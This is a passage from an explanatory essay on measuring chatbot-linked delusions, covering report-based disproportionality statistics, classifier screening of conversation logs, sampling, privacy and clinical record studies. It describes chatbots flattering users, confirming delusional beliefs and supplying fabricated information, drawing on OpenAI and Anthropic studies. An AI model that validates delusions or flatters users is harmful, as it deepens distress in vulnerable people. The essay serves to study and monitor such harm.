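Evans and colleagues tried the method on Yellow Card reports about 15 newly marketed drugs. It produced 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably reflected the patients' underlying disease, and 17% (about 80) needed further evaluation. The 70% is reassuring because the method found real reactions from the reports alone. These figures don't show how many real reactions it missed.

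The method can also detect problems early. The FDA describes a later analysis of reports about a heart defibrillator whose leads were fracturing. The analysts found that data mining could have flagged the problem in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods did. But they already knew which device to look for, so the advantage would probably have been smaller at the time.

Chatbot A's PRR depends partly on how many reports it receives about other problems, so a PRR of 3.0 does not mean that A is three times as dangerous. Suppose A receives 400 complaints about a confusing new price plan. Delusion reports now make up 30 of its 600 reports, or 5%, and the PRR falls to 1.0 although just as many people are ill. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, advise against using these measures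 to rank drugs by safety. They cite a review of 100 randomly chosen disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence of causation or used the results to compare drugs' safety.

### Why small counts need shrinking

A real database contains many such tables. With 50 chatbots and 40 kinds of harm, there are 2,000 combinations to test. A rule that flagged every ratio whose 95% interval lay entirely above 1 would flag about 50 of them (about 2.5%) by chance, even if the chatbots were all alike.

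The most extreme ratios of observed to expected reports tend to come from the smallest counts. If a rarely used chatbot has one report of a rare harm, and the expected number is 0.01, the ratio is 100. Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by starting from a prior, which is an assumption about how large such ratios usually are, and adjusting the estimate only a little for one report but a lot for many.

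*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) works through this example with a simple prior whose average is 1. The estimate becomes (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5), so the ratio of 100 shrinks to 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or 2.94. The same calculation lowers chatbot A's ratio only from 2.14 to 2.10. The information component of 1.07 is the base-2 logarithm of 2.10, so adding 0.5 to the observed and expected counts in its formula is a mild form of shrinkage.

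Even after shrinking, the single report has a higher estimate than chatbot A. Analysts therefore usually screen on the lower end of the 95% interval, for which *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* gives an approximation:

IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3 ÷ √(observed + 0.5) − 2 ÷ (observed + 0.5)^1.5

This gives about 0.46 for chatbot A and −2.2 for the single report. Only A is above zero, the usual threshold.

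The statistician William DuMouchel estimated the prior from the database itself. In *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), he analyzed an FDA table with millions of cells, most of which held 0 or 1 reports. His method assumes that the true ratios fall into two groups, which in most databases are a large group with ratios close to 1 and a small group with higher ratios. A computer finds the sizes and shapes of the two groups that best fit all the cells at once, then combines this prior with each cell's count. A cell with a single report gets an estimate close to the ratios in the large group, because a stray report is much more common than a real hazard.

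In FDA data, shrinkage reduces a ratio of 10,000 based on one report to a score near 1. Combinations with four or more reports can produce clear signals much more easily. A common rule flags a combination only if the lower end of the score's 90% interval is at least 2.

Shrinkage reduces false alarms but delays detection. The first two reports of a real new harm will look unremarkable, so somebody still has to read them. DuMouchel's method may also work less well for chatbots than for drugs, because a database with a dozen products provides little information for estimating a prior. Tan and colleagues warn that the method performs poorly with large numbers of empty cells, some of which will always be empty. For instance, a chatbot without a voice mode will never have a report of harm from its voice.

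### News coverage

Shrinkage does not correct for changes in who reports. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about delusions and chatbot A, and 60 more people report delusions involving A. A now has 90 delusion reports out of 260, or 34.6%, and its PRR rises from 3.0 to about 6.9, although nobody's risk has changed. All 60 reports may be genuine, because 369 of A's 399 episodes had gone unreported before the article.

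Drug safety researchers call this stimulated reporting, or notoriety bias. It can spread to similar products. Cutroneo and colleagues note that after the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown rose for other drugs of its class. If the article about chatbot A tripled delusion reports for every chatbot, A's PRR would fall to 2.5, because delusions would make up a larger share of every chatbot's reports. The odds ratio would stay at 3.35. This is a good reason to calculate both, but coverage is seldom so even, because articles tend to name one product.

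Publicity may well have prompted some of the reports in the existing data, an effect called stimulated reporting. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), news reports about harm from heavy chatbot use went from few to many in the summer of 2025. The Human Line Project began collecting its 185 accounts that August.

Analysts can look for the effect by comparing each report's date with the date symptoms began. News coverage should prompt reports of episodes from many earlier months, while a harmful update should produce episodes that begin after its release. Analysts can also recalculate the ratio month by month. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found that notoriety affects the detection of drug signals less than people once thought. This may not be true for chatbots, because a surge of 60 reports would be a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands the FDA receives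 each year but could make up most of a new database.

### Differences between users

Chatbot A may also have a high ratio because of who uses it. Drug researchers call one version of this problem confounding by indication. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so people would report pancreatitis while taking diabetes drugs even if the drugs didn't cause it. In the same way, users of a companion chatbot that appeals to lonely people will report loneliness even if the chatbot didn't cause it.

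Heavy use can have the same effect. Here are the same 1,000 reports, divided by the user's pattern of use:

| Invented figures | Chatbot A: delusions / all reports | Other chatbots: delusions / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 27 / 100 | 17 / 64 | 1.0 |
| Other users | 3 / 100 | 23 / 736 | 1.0 |
| All users | 30 / 200 | 40 / 800 | 3.0 |

Within each group, delusions make up nearly the same share of reports for A as for its rivals. The overall PRR is 3.0 only because half of A's reports come from heavy users, compared with 8% of its rivals'. Chatbot A may still be at fault, since its design may keep people talking and so give it more heavy users. In that case, the company would need to look at what prolongs conversations as well as how the model answers a deluded user. Making this table requires a question about pattern of use on the reporting form.

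### Harm that every chatbot shares, and masking

If every chatbot causes the same harm, comparing them will not reveal it. Suppose delusions make up 15% of reports for the other chatbots too, or 120 out of 800. Chatbot A's PRR is then 1.0, even though its users are no better off. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a signal as evidence of safety. This is especially relevant here because most chatbots are trained in similar ways and may share a tendency to flatter.

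The remedy is to include products of a different kind. If the database also held 4,000 reports about search engines and social media, of which 80 (2%) concerned delusions, the PRR for all chatbots together would be 7.5. These products are imperfect comparators, because a family that has read about AI psychosis will think of reporting a chatbot but probably not a search engine. Social media may also feed some delusions, which would make the chatbots' ratio too low.

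Masking is a related problem in which many reports about one product hide a signal for another. Suppose chatbot B, one of the "other" chatbots in the original table, has 12 delusion reports out of 100.

| Invented figures | Delusion share for B | Delusion share for the comparison group | PRR for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with all other chatbots, including A | 12% | 6.4% | 1.9 |
| The same, after the article about A | 12% | 12.3% | 1.0 |
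| Compared with all other chatbots, excluding A | 12% | 4.0% | 3.0 |

B narrowly fails the Evans criteria with A in the comparison group, and after the article B's signal disappears. With A removed, B's PRR is 3.0. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend rerunning the analysis without the suspected competitor. They prefer to start with the whole database and use narrower comparisons as checks, because a narrow comparison can also hide a real harm that all the chosen products share.

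### A product's age and its versions

Reporting changes as a product gets older. Some drugs show the Weber effect, a peak in reports during roughly the first 18 months on sale, though Cutroneo and colleagues caution that it does not apply to every drug. A peak that affects all harms equally leaves the PRR unchanged, but with chatbots the mix of reported harms may well change too. Users notice faults in a new model on the first day, whereas a delusion may take weeks to develop and longer to be reported. Suppose a model has ten delusion reports every month, but its other reports fall from 190 in the first month to 40 in the sixth as the company fixes faults. Delusions then rise from 5% to 20% of reports with no change in risk. Comparing versions at the same age is therefore fairer.

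Analysts also have to know which version each report concerns. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* describes a test of three versions of ChatGPT on 79 prompts with psychotic content and 79 neutral ones. For the free version, the odds of a response being rated less appropriate were 43 times as high for the psychotic prompts as for the neutral ones. For GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, they were nine times as high. A single ratio for ChatGPT as a whole would average over differences of this size.

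Wrong version labels blur them too. Suppose chatbot A has 100 reports about an old version, five of which involve delusions, and 100 about a new version, 25 of which do. Compared with the 5% rate for the other chatbots, the old version has a PRR of 1.0 and the new one 5.0. If 40% of the reports about each version are labeled with the other version, the PRRs become 2.6 and 3.4. The new version's PRR is then only 1.3 times the old one's, instead of five times, and the old version also looks hazardous.

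Mistakes of this kind are likely because reports arrive late. Among the 185 accounts, the median duration of symptoms was four months in those that included one. Many reports that arrive just after a release will therefore concern the previous version, and an analyst who goes by the date of the report will blame the wrong one. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest secure conversation logs that investigators could consult after an incident, like a flight recorder. Logs that included the model version with each reply would largely solve this problem for users who agreed to share them.

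### Why the published counts follow market share

Of the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 126 involved ChatGPT, 15 Character.AI (a service where people talk to invented characters), eight Gemini and seven Claude. ChatGPT was involved in 18 times as many accounts as Claude, but that does not show that it is 18 times as harmful.

But ChatGPT also has far more users. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* puts OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main generative AI services at about 60% to 75% during 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT's share of the accounts was 68%, which is about what we would expect if every service were equally harmful and its users equally likely to report. The relatives' form may also have discouraged reports about products such as Gemini and Claude, because people had to choose "Other" and type the name, while ChatGPT,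 Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI had their own boxes.

The obvious correction is to divide by the number of users. The same framework puts ChatGPT at 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million that December, and Character.AI at 45 million monthly users in 2025.

| Accounts per million users | ChatGPT | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts, ChatGPT's January user count | 0.42 | 0.33 |
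| All accounts, ChatGPT's December user count | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Users' own accounts, December count | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Accounts by relatives and others, December count | 0.08 | 0.04 |

ChatGPT looks worse with January's figure than with December's. With December's figure, Character.AI's rate is more than four times ChatGPT's if we count only what users wrote about themselves, but about half of ChatGPT's if we count only what other people wrote. Character.AI's rate in the second comparison rests on two accounts. Even so, the difference suggests that reporting habits may affect the results. Character.AI is popular with teenagers, who may be more willing to fill in a form than to let their parents see their conversations.

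The table also divides Character.AI's reports by monthly users and the other product's by weekly users, which makes Character.AI's rate too low by comparison. Better user numbers would fix that and settle which month to use. But dividing by users helps only if both groups are equally likely to report, and their reporting habits visibly differ.

Disproportionality analysis doesn't need user numbers, but some versions of it work poorly when one product dominates the reports. If ChatGPT accounts for 68% of all reports, we would expect it to account for 68% of the delusion reports. Even if every delusion report named ChatGPT, the observed number would be only 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5, times the expected number. A rule that requires twice the expected number, such as the one commonly used with DuMouchel's score, could never flag it. The PRR and odds ratio have no such ceiling because they exclude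 the product's own reports from the comparison group.

### What a chatbot database would need

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of chatbot reports. The study of the 185 accounts tallies their features but does not test whether any product has more delusion reports than expected. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* finds no agreed way to analyse AI incident data and no validated method for monitoring AI systems after release.

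The existing collections are poorly suited to the method. The Human Line Project asks only about harm to mental health, so it has few of the unrelated reports that form the background. Incident databases cover more kinds of harm, but the OECD's database groups articles within a four-day window, so a story covered again a week later may be counted as a second incident.

A suitable database would need:

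- **Many kinds of harm.** Reports of bad medical advice, fraud, privacy breaches and ordinary faults supply the "other" column, and the form must not steer people towards delusions.
- **Many products.** In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, the vast majority of 943 American reports about AI medical devices concerned just two products, a machine for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. With so few products, one company's bad month changes everyone else's ratio.
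- **Dated versions.** Each record should hold the model version at the onset of symptoms, and the dates of onset and report.
- **Outside comparators.** Search engines and social media should be on the same form, with the same questions.
- **Individual records.** Analysts need these to remove duplicates and separate heavy users from the rest.

Drug databases differ in how much the public can see. Mukhopadhyay and Markatou (2025) describe seven of them in *SurVigilance*. The World Health Organization's database holds more than 30 million reports, but the public can see only totals, while the FDA lets anyone download individual reports with identifying details removed. A chatbot database could be far smaller and still be useful, since Cutroneo and colleagues mention that the method has been used on databases of only about 500 reports. If 7% of 500 reports concerned delusions, there would be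 35 delusion reports across all products and versions. That would be enough to notice a large difference between two major chatbots but not to compare a dozen model versions.

Comparing reports would mainly help detect harms that are rare in people who don't use chatbots, such as an unfamiliar delusion that appears in several reports about one model. For harms with many other causes, such as delusions in general, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend using health records instead.

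## Screening conversation records

Comparing reports works only for reported harm, but a chatbot company can also search its conversation records, which cover every user. Staff can't read them all, so the company uses automatic classifiers to label messages or conversations, adds up the labels for each user, and has people check a sample of the results.

The company knows how many people it screened, so it can calculate a rate. But the rate depends heavily on what it counts and how often the classifier is wrong.

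### Messages, conversations and users

Classifying messages one at a time is simple, but it makes them easy to misread. "They're all listening to me now" could come from someone with a persecutory delusion, a novelist, or a teacher whose class has settled down. Moore and colleagues therefore also gave their classifier the three preceding messages. In their study of voice-mode users, Phang and colleagues gave their classifier the whole conversation and told it to ignore stories that the user wanted help writing.

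Checking isolated messages also misses people who are ill. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses the conversations that Moore and colleagues collected and finds that 15.3% of the users' messages endorsed a delusion. Every user's record showed signs of delusions, but a reviewer who read one random message from each record would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Classifying whole conversations provides more context, but one episode can spread over dozens of conversations. To count the people affected, the company has to link each person's conversations. It also has to choose a time window. A one-week count includes long episodes more often than short ones, because someone ill for four months will appear in about 17 weekly counts.

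### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
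| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer calculated that 0.07% of them was 560,000 people.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real use. In the announcement, OpenAI does not report how many conversations it examined, its detection system's error rates, or whether it corrected the results for those errors. OpenAI's guide also lists isolated delusions as a less severe sign, but the published figure is for psychosis and mania. That figure may therefore leave out people like Allan Brooks, who had one grand belief and few other symptoms.

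The shares of messages are less informative than they seem. If users with signs of psychosis or mania wrote as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show those signs. If they wrote ten times as much, about one in 70 would. The published figures are consistent with both cases. For suicide, the two columns use different definitions, so they can't be compared.

The weekly figures also do not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people show signs every week, but about 3.6% if different people do so each week and the user base stays the same.

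OpenAI's later posts on the subject give no newer estimate. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new tests that simulate long conversations, but gives no new rates, and neither does a further post in May 2026. The original announcement warned that the estimates might change significantly and that later ones might not be comparable, so a new figure might not show a trend.

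Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The October announcement partly fits this pattern, since its subtitle advertises a 65–80% reduction in undesirable replies. But a company concerned only with its image would probably not have published a figure that implies 560,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or mania.

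### How often a flag is right

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are affected. When a condition is rare, the positive predictive value can be very low even if sensitivity and specificity are high.

Suppose 0.07% of 1 million users, or 700 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90%.

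| Invented error rates | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% specificity | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% specificity | 630 | 999 | 39% |

At 99% specificity, the classifier flags 1.06% of users, about 15 times the true share. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

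The correction is very sensitive to small errors in the classifier's estimated specificity. If a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 0.07% of users, the true share is 0.067% if its specificity is 99.99%, but only 0.022% if its specificity is 99.95%. To tell these two cases apart, the company would need to check well over 10,000 unaffected users, since 10,000 would produce about one false flag in the first case and five in the second. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures.

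Human reviewers can remove false flags, but there may be too many flags to check. On a service with 10 million weekly users, the classifier with 99% specificity would produce about 106,000 flags a week. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take about 760 people working 35 hours a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it was responsible for.

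If the company only wants a rate, reviewers can read a random sample of flags instead. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate the predictive value to within about 5 percentage points. Reviewers will sometimes disagree, though. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

Finding the cases that a classifier misses is much harder. In the table, it misses 70 people, or about 1 in 14,000 of those it does not flag. The company can instead run the classifier on known cases, such as confirmed reports or donated conversations, and see how many it catches. This will probably overstate the share of cases it catches, because known cases tend to be the obvious ones.

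### Anthropic's disempowerment study

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe their methods in much more detail in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 to look for "disempowerment". They define this as a person coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

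The measure closest to delusion reinforcement is "reality distortion potential", rated from none to severe. A conversation is rated severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. The study rated the potential for harm because a conversation seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do.

The analysis had four steps:

1. A small Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 (about 7%).
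2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation on seven scales, including reality distortion, emotional attachment and vulnerability.
3. The same model wrote short descriptions of what happened in the conversations.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading the conversations.

About 0.076% of all conversations, or roughly 1,140, had severe reality distortion potential. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. One group of about 50 such conversations included people who had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and most of them still held the belief. Claude more often validated what users already thought than invented something false, and in most groups the distortion grew during the conversation.

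A chatbot can distort reality without the user being deluded, so the figure of 0.076% is not a rate of delusions. Among the moderate and severe cases, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. For example, a chatbot distorts reality if it confidently tells someone that their former partner will be back within ten days.

To test the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a separate test, the small model removed about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it removed conversations with severe reality distortion at the same rate, their true share would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%.

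False positives could make a bigger difference. Even if the larger model had wrongly rated none of the 50 conversations as severe, the rule of three would allow a false-positive rate of up to 6%. Since 7% of conversations reached this model, that would produce false severe ratings in 0.44% of all conversations, nearly six times the reported rate. The real error rate is probably far lower, because the test deliberately included many conversations that looked severe and the model was rarely wrong by more than one level. But 50 conversations are too few to confirm a rate below one in a thousand, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. They also suggest that 0.048% is likely to be a lower bound, since people may act on a false belief without telling Claude, but that is true only if the classifier missed more cases than it wrongly counted.

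The study also looked for a trend over time. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, it used more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe ratings became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This might reflect a change in Claude, in its users, or in who gives feedback. As models improve, fewer people may complain about basic failures, so troubling conversations would make up a larger share of those that still get feedback.

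Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. A company that looked for harm only among badly rated conversations would therefore miss much of it.

### Why a rate per conversation cannot show who is affected

Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation, so their results cannot show whether the same few people account for many of the severe conversations. They calculate that, at the rate they found, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones daily. Over 30 days, that is 2.28 million severe conversations, which could come from 2.28 million people who had one each or from 76,000 people who had one every day.

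A single piece of flattery might not affect most of the 2.28 million people much, but someone who hears every day that the government is watching them is in much more danger. Linking conversations by user would distinguish these cases, but it introduces another error.

### How long use creates false flags

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and the company counts any user with a flagged conversation as affected. If each conversation has the same independent chance of error, the chance of wrongly counting a user with n conversations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

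| Invented rule for counting a user | User with 5 conversations | User with 300 conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged conversation | 0.5% | 26% | 52 |
| At least two flagged conversations | 0.001% | 3.7% | about 3,700 |

If the example service's heavy users had 300 conversations each and everyone else had five, the first rule would wrongly count about 25,900 heavy users and 49,400 others as cases. The heaviest 1% of users would make up 34% of the "cases" even if nobody were ill. Requiring two flags removes most of the false cases but makes the remaining ones even more concentrated among heavy users.

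Real errors cluster by user. A novelist writing about a paranoid detective may get dozens of false flags, while another heavy user gets none. This clustering would reduce the number of people wrongly counted, but requiring two flags before counting someone would do little to exclude the novelist.

The same length bias occurs within conversations. Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as positive if any message triggered the classifier, which gives long conversations more chances of a false result. They tested a correction that asks how likely a flag would be to turn up in a standard number of messages drawn at random:

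score = 1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

N is the number of messages in the conversation, m is the number flagged, K is the standard number of messages, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b messages from a. With K set at 10, a 200-message conversation scores 0.05 if one message is flagged and about 0.66 if 20 are. A ten-message conversation with one flag scores 1. When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to their trial, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern was similar, so length bias explained only part of the link between heavy use and emotional conversations.

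The correction helps compare groups but would be dangerous to use for finding people in trouble, because a user who states a genuine suicide plan once in 200 messages would also score 0.05.

To compare users fairly, the company can classify the same number of randomly chosen conversations from each person. It can also compare each user's flags with the number expected by chance. If the classifier wrongly flags about one in 1,000 harmless conversations, a user with 300 of them should have about 0.3 false flags. One flag is therefore weak evidence of harm, though ten would be hard to explain by chance. Phang and colleagues used the share of each person's conversations that triggered a classifier, which also keeps heavy users from ranking higher just because they have more conversations. But three genuine warnings among 300 conversations are then only 1% and would be easy to overlook.

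### Choosing whom to sample

Careful review is expensive, so the company should sample the users whose records are most likely to contain episodes. In the example service, a random sample of 10,000 users would contain an average of 0.2 episodes in three months under the old model, and about 82% of such samples would contain none. A random sample of 10,000 heavy users would contain an average of ten under the old model and 30 under the new one. Reviewers would probably notice that change, because a sample with an expected count of ten will usually contain between four and 17.

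In a stratified sample, the company divides users into groups and samples each group at its own rate. It then multiplies each result by a weight, the number of users in the group divided by the number sampled. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every episode in the records they read.

| Invented figures, old model | Users | Sampled | Weight | Episodes found | Estimated episodes |
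|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Other users | 9,900,000 | 10,000 | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| All users | 10,000,000 | 20,000 | – | 10 | 100 |

Without weights, ten episodes among 20,000 people would suggest a rate of 50 per 100,000, about 25 times the true rate for the whole service. The weighted estimate of 100 is right for heavy users, although chance could put the true number anywhere from about 48 to 184. But it includes none of the 99 episodes among everyone else. The sample of other users has only about a 1 in 10 chance of including one of these episodes, which would then count as 990 and raise the estimated total to 1,090. The method gives the correct total of 199 on average over many samples, but any single sample like this gives an estimate far from 199.

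Sampling the other users by the classifier's flags works better. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of their episodes over the three months and wrongly flags 0.1% of unaffected users. It flags about 10,000 people, including 89 who have had an episode, whereas a random sample of 10,000 would include 0.1 episodes on average. The classifier still misses ten episodes among the nearly 9.9 million people it doesn't flag, so the total remains uncertain if nobody has measured its sensitivity well.

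Convenient samples can also mislead by underrepresenting speakers of some languages. Phang and colleagues, for example, studied mostly English-speaking power users, so their results may not apply to a model that behaves worse in Portuguese.

### Looking for change within a person

A person's own history is often a better baseline than the average user. A novelist may write about conspiracies every week for years, but if someone who normally asks for recipes starts discussing a secret mission until dawn, the change is a reason for concern.

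Phang and colleagues tried a simple version of this with their voice-mode power users. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to those shares. Most people's lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group's rose. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the rises. Some of the falls may just reflect people returning to their normal use, because they entered the study on an unusually busy day.

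*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses a more elaborate model, in which messages from each side affect later ones and the effect fades with time. This model fitted the conversations far better than one in which users influenced the chatbot but the chatbot did not influence users, and the difference was much too large to be chance. The chatbot's earlier messages therefore helped to predict whether the user would later endorse a delusion, which is a good reason to monitor both sides of a conversation. The study does not show that the method could identify a new case, because all the conversations came from people who reported harm.

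Searching millions of people for sudden changes will also find many harmless ones. Suppose a change detector catches every episode in the example service and wrongly signals one in 10,000 users each week, or 1,000 people. Under the old model there are about 15 real episodes a week, so only 1.5% of its signals are right. The company can still use the totals to compare the models, provided it looks at heavy users separately:

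| Invented figures, signals in three months | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 13,199 | 13,399 |
| Heavy users | 230 | 430 |

Across all users, the 200 extra episodes are hard to detect among 13,000 false signals because chance could easily produce a rise of that size. Among heavy users there are only 130 false signals, so the increase is obvious. This calculation assumes that heavy users are no more likely than others to produce a false signal, so the company would have to correct for length bias first.

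OpenAI already connects some warning signs across conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them to respond more carefully later. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions, and they are meant to improve replies. Still, they show that a company can follow a risk over time without keeping a permanent psychological file.

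### Signs are not outcomes

Even a perfect classifier would find only what people reveal in their conversations, and some who are harmed never mention losing a job or going to hospital.

Suppose 0.07% of the example service's users, or 7,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. The new model causes about 15 extra episodes a week, and if each lasts four weeks, about 60 more people will show signs at any one time. The weekly share would rise from 0.070% to 0.0706%, so a company that published it to two decimal places would report no change even though the risk to heavy users had tripled.

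OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. This is an improvement in ChatGPT's behaviour, but it doesn't show how many fewer people became ill. If the new replies make users less willing to discuss their beliefs, signs of those beliefs may also become rarer in conversation records while the beliefs remain.

OpenAI also redirects some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The safer models will handle more conversations with distressed people, so a simple comparison between models could make them look more dangerous than the models those people originally chose. Analysts should therefore compare users by the model they started with, and record which model wrote each reply.

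### People who leave or switch

A user whose warning signs stop may have recovered, but they may also be in hospital, or a relative may have taken away their phone. Counting only people who are still active has the same problem of informative censoring as the trials. If half of the 300 heavy users who fall ill under the new model stop using it before the company takes its monthly sample, the company will find at most 150 of them.

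The company can reduce this problem by choosing its sample at the start of a period and keeping everyone in it, including those who stop using the AI. It should also count people who disappear after several weeks of increasing signs as a separate group. Most people who close an account have probably lost interest, so an unexplained absence should not count as an episode. But if such absences became twice as common after a release, the company should find out why.

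Switching between chatbots is harder to handle. It helped Allan Brooks, but another user might switch to one that encourages a belief the previous chatbot had begun to challenge. The first company would see what looked like a recovery, and the second would see a delusion but not how it began. Neither could reconstruct the episode without information from the user or someone who knows them.

### Privacy, consent and profiling

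People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and screening can expose this information even when it is meant to help. The published studies used three main approaches.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that shows researchers group summaries instead of conversations. This protects users but makes errors harder to find. During development, the researchers noticed that the summaries did not always match the conversations. They also say that privacy restrictions limited their analysis to single conversations.

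Phang and colleagues linked each user's conversations through an internal identifier but stored only the classifiers' labels. This shows that researchers can follow people over time without reading what they wrote. The labels are still sensitive, since a record that someone often seeks emotional support reveals a lot about them.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants explicitly agreed to analysis of their individual data. Moore and colleagues used donated conversations, and the Human Line Project removed identifying details from those it supplied. Consent allows much closer study, but few people may give it. If 1% of the example service's heavy users joined a research panel, their 1,000 records would include about one episode in three months under the old model. People who became suspicious of the company would also be likely to withdraw just when their records became most informative.

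Publishing only totals can still reveal who someone is. If a company reports one case of a rare delusion in a small country, the person's family may recognise it. Companies can combine small groups before publishing, but for rare harms this may hide the cluster that investigators need to see.

The strongest objection is to building profiles of vulnerable users. A list of people who may be psychotic, suicidal or unusually attached to a chatbot would be valuable to advertisers, insurers, hostile relatives and blackmailers. A company might be tempted to use it to keep lonely people subscribed. At a positive predictive value of 6%, 94% of the people flagged as possibly psychotic would be listed by mistake, and most would never know. People who suspected that the list existed might also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who confide in nobody else.

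The reply is that the company already holds the conversations, which are far more revealing than any label derived from them. It keeps that information even if it refuses to link the conversations, so refusing mainly prevents it from learning whether a few people are being harmed repeatedly. A company that prefers not to know could easily present its refusal as respect for privacy.

I think the reply justifies counting cases, but not keeping a permanent list of names. Software can link each user's conversations under a random code, count how many users in each group have repeated signs, and delete the individual labels after a few months. The company should keep the labels away from its advertising and sales staff, and let an outside auditor check that it does. Contacting or restricting individual users requires a separate justification, because a false flag would then affect the user directly.

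## Using clinics and health records

Clinicians can see outcomes that don't appear in conversation records, such as whether someone lost touch with reality, needed hospital care or recovered. They also see people who have stopped using the chatbot. The cheapest way to use their knowledge is to search their existing notes, as researchers in Tennessee and Denmark have done.

### The Vanderbilt study

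Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues therefore searched the centre's mental health notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related keywords, such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" in an earlier version of their paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes, removed incidental matches and sorted the remaining patients into three groups, agreeing 86.1% of the time. This left 73 of 215,712 patients.

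| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | Neutral chatbot use | Delusions about AI, no recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Earlier psychiatric admission | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |

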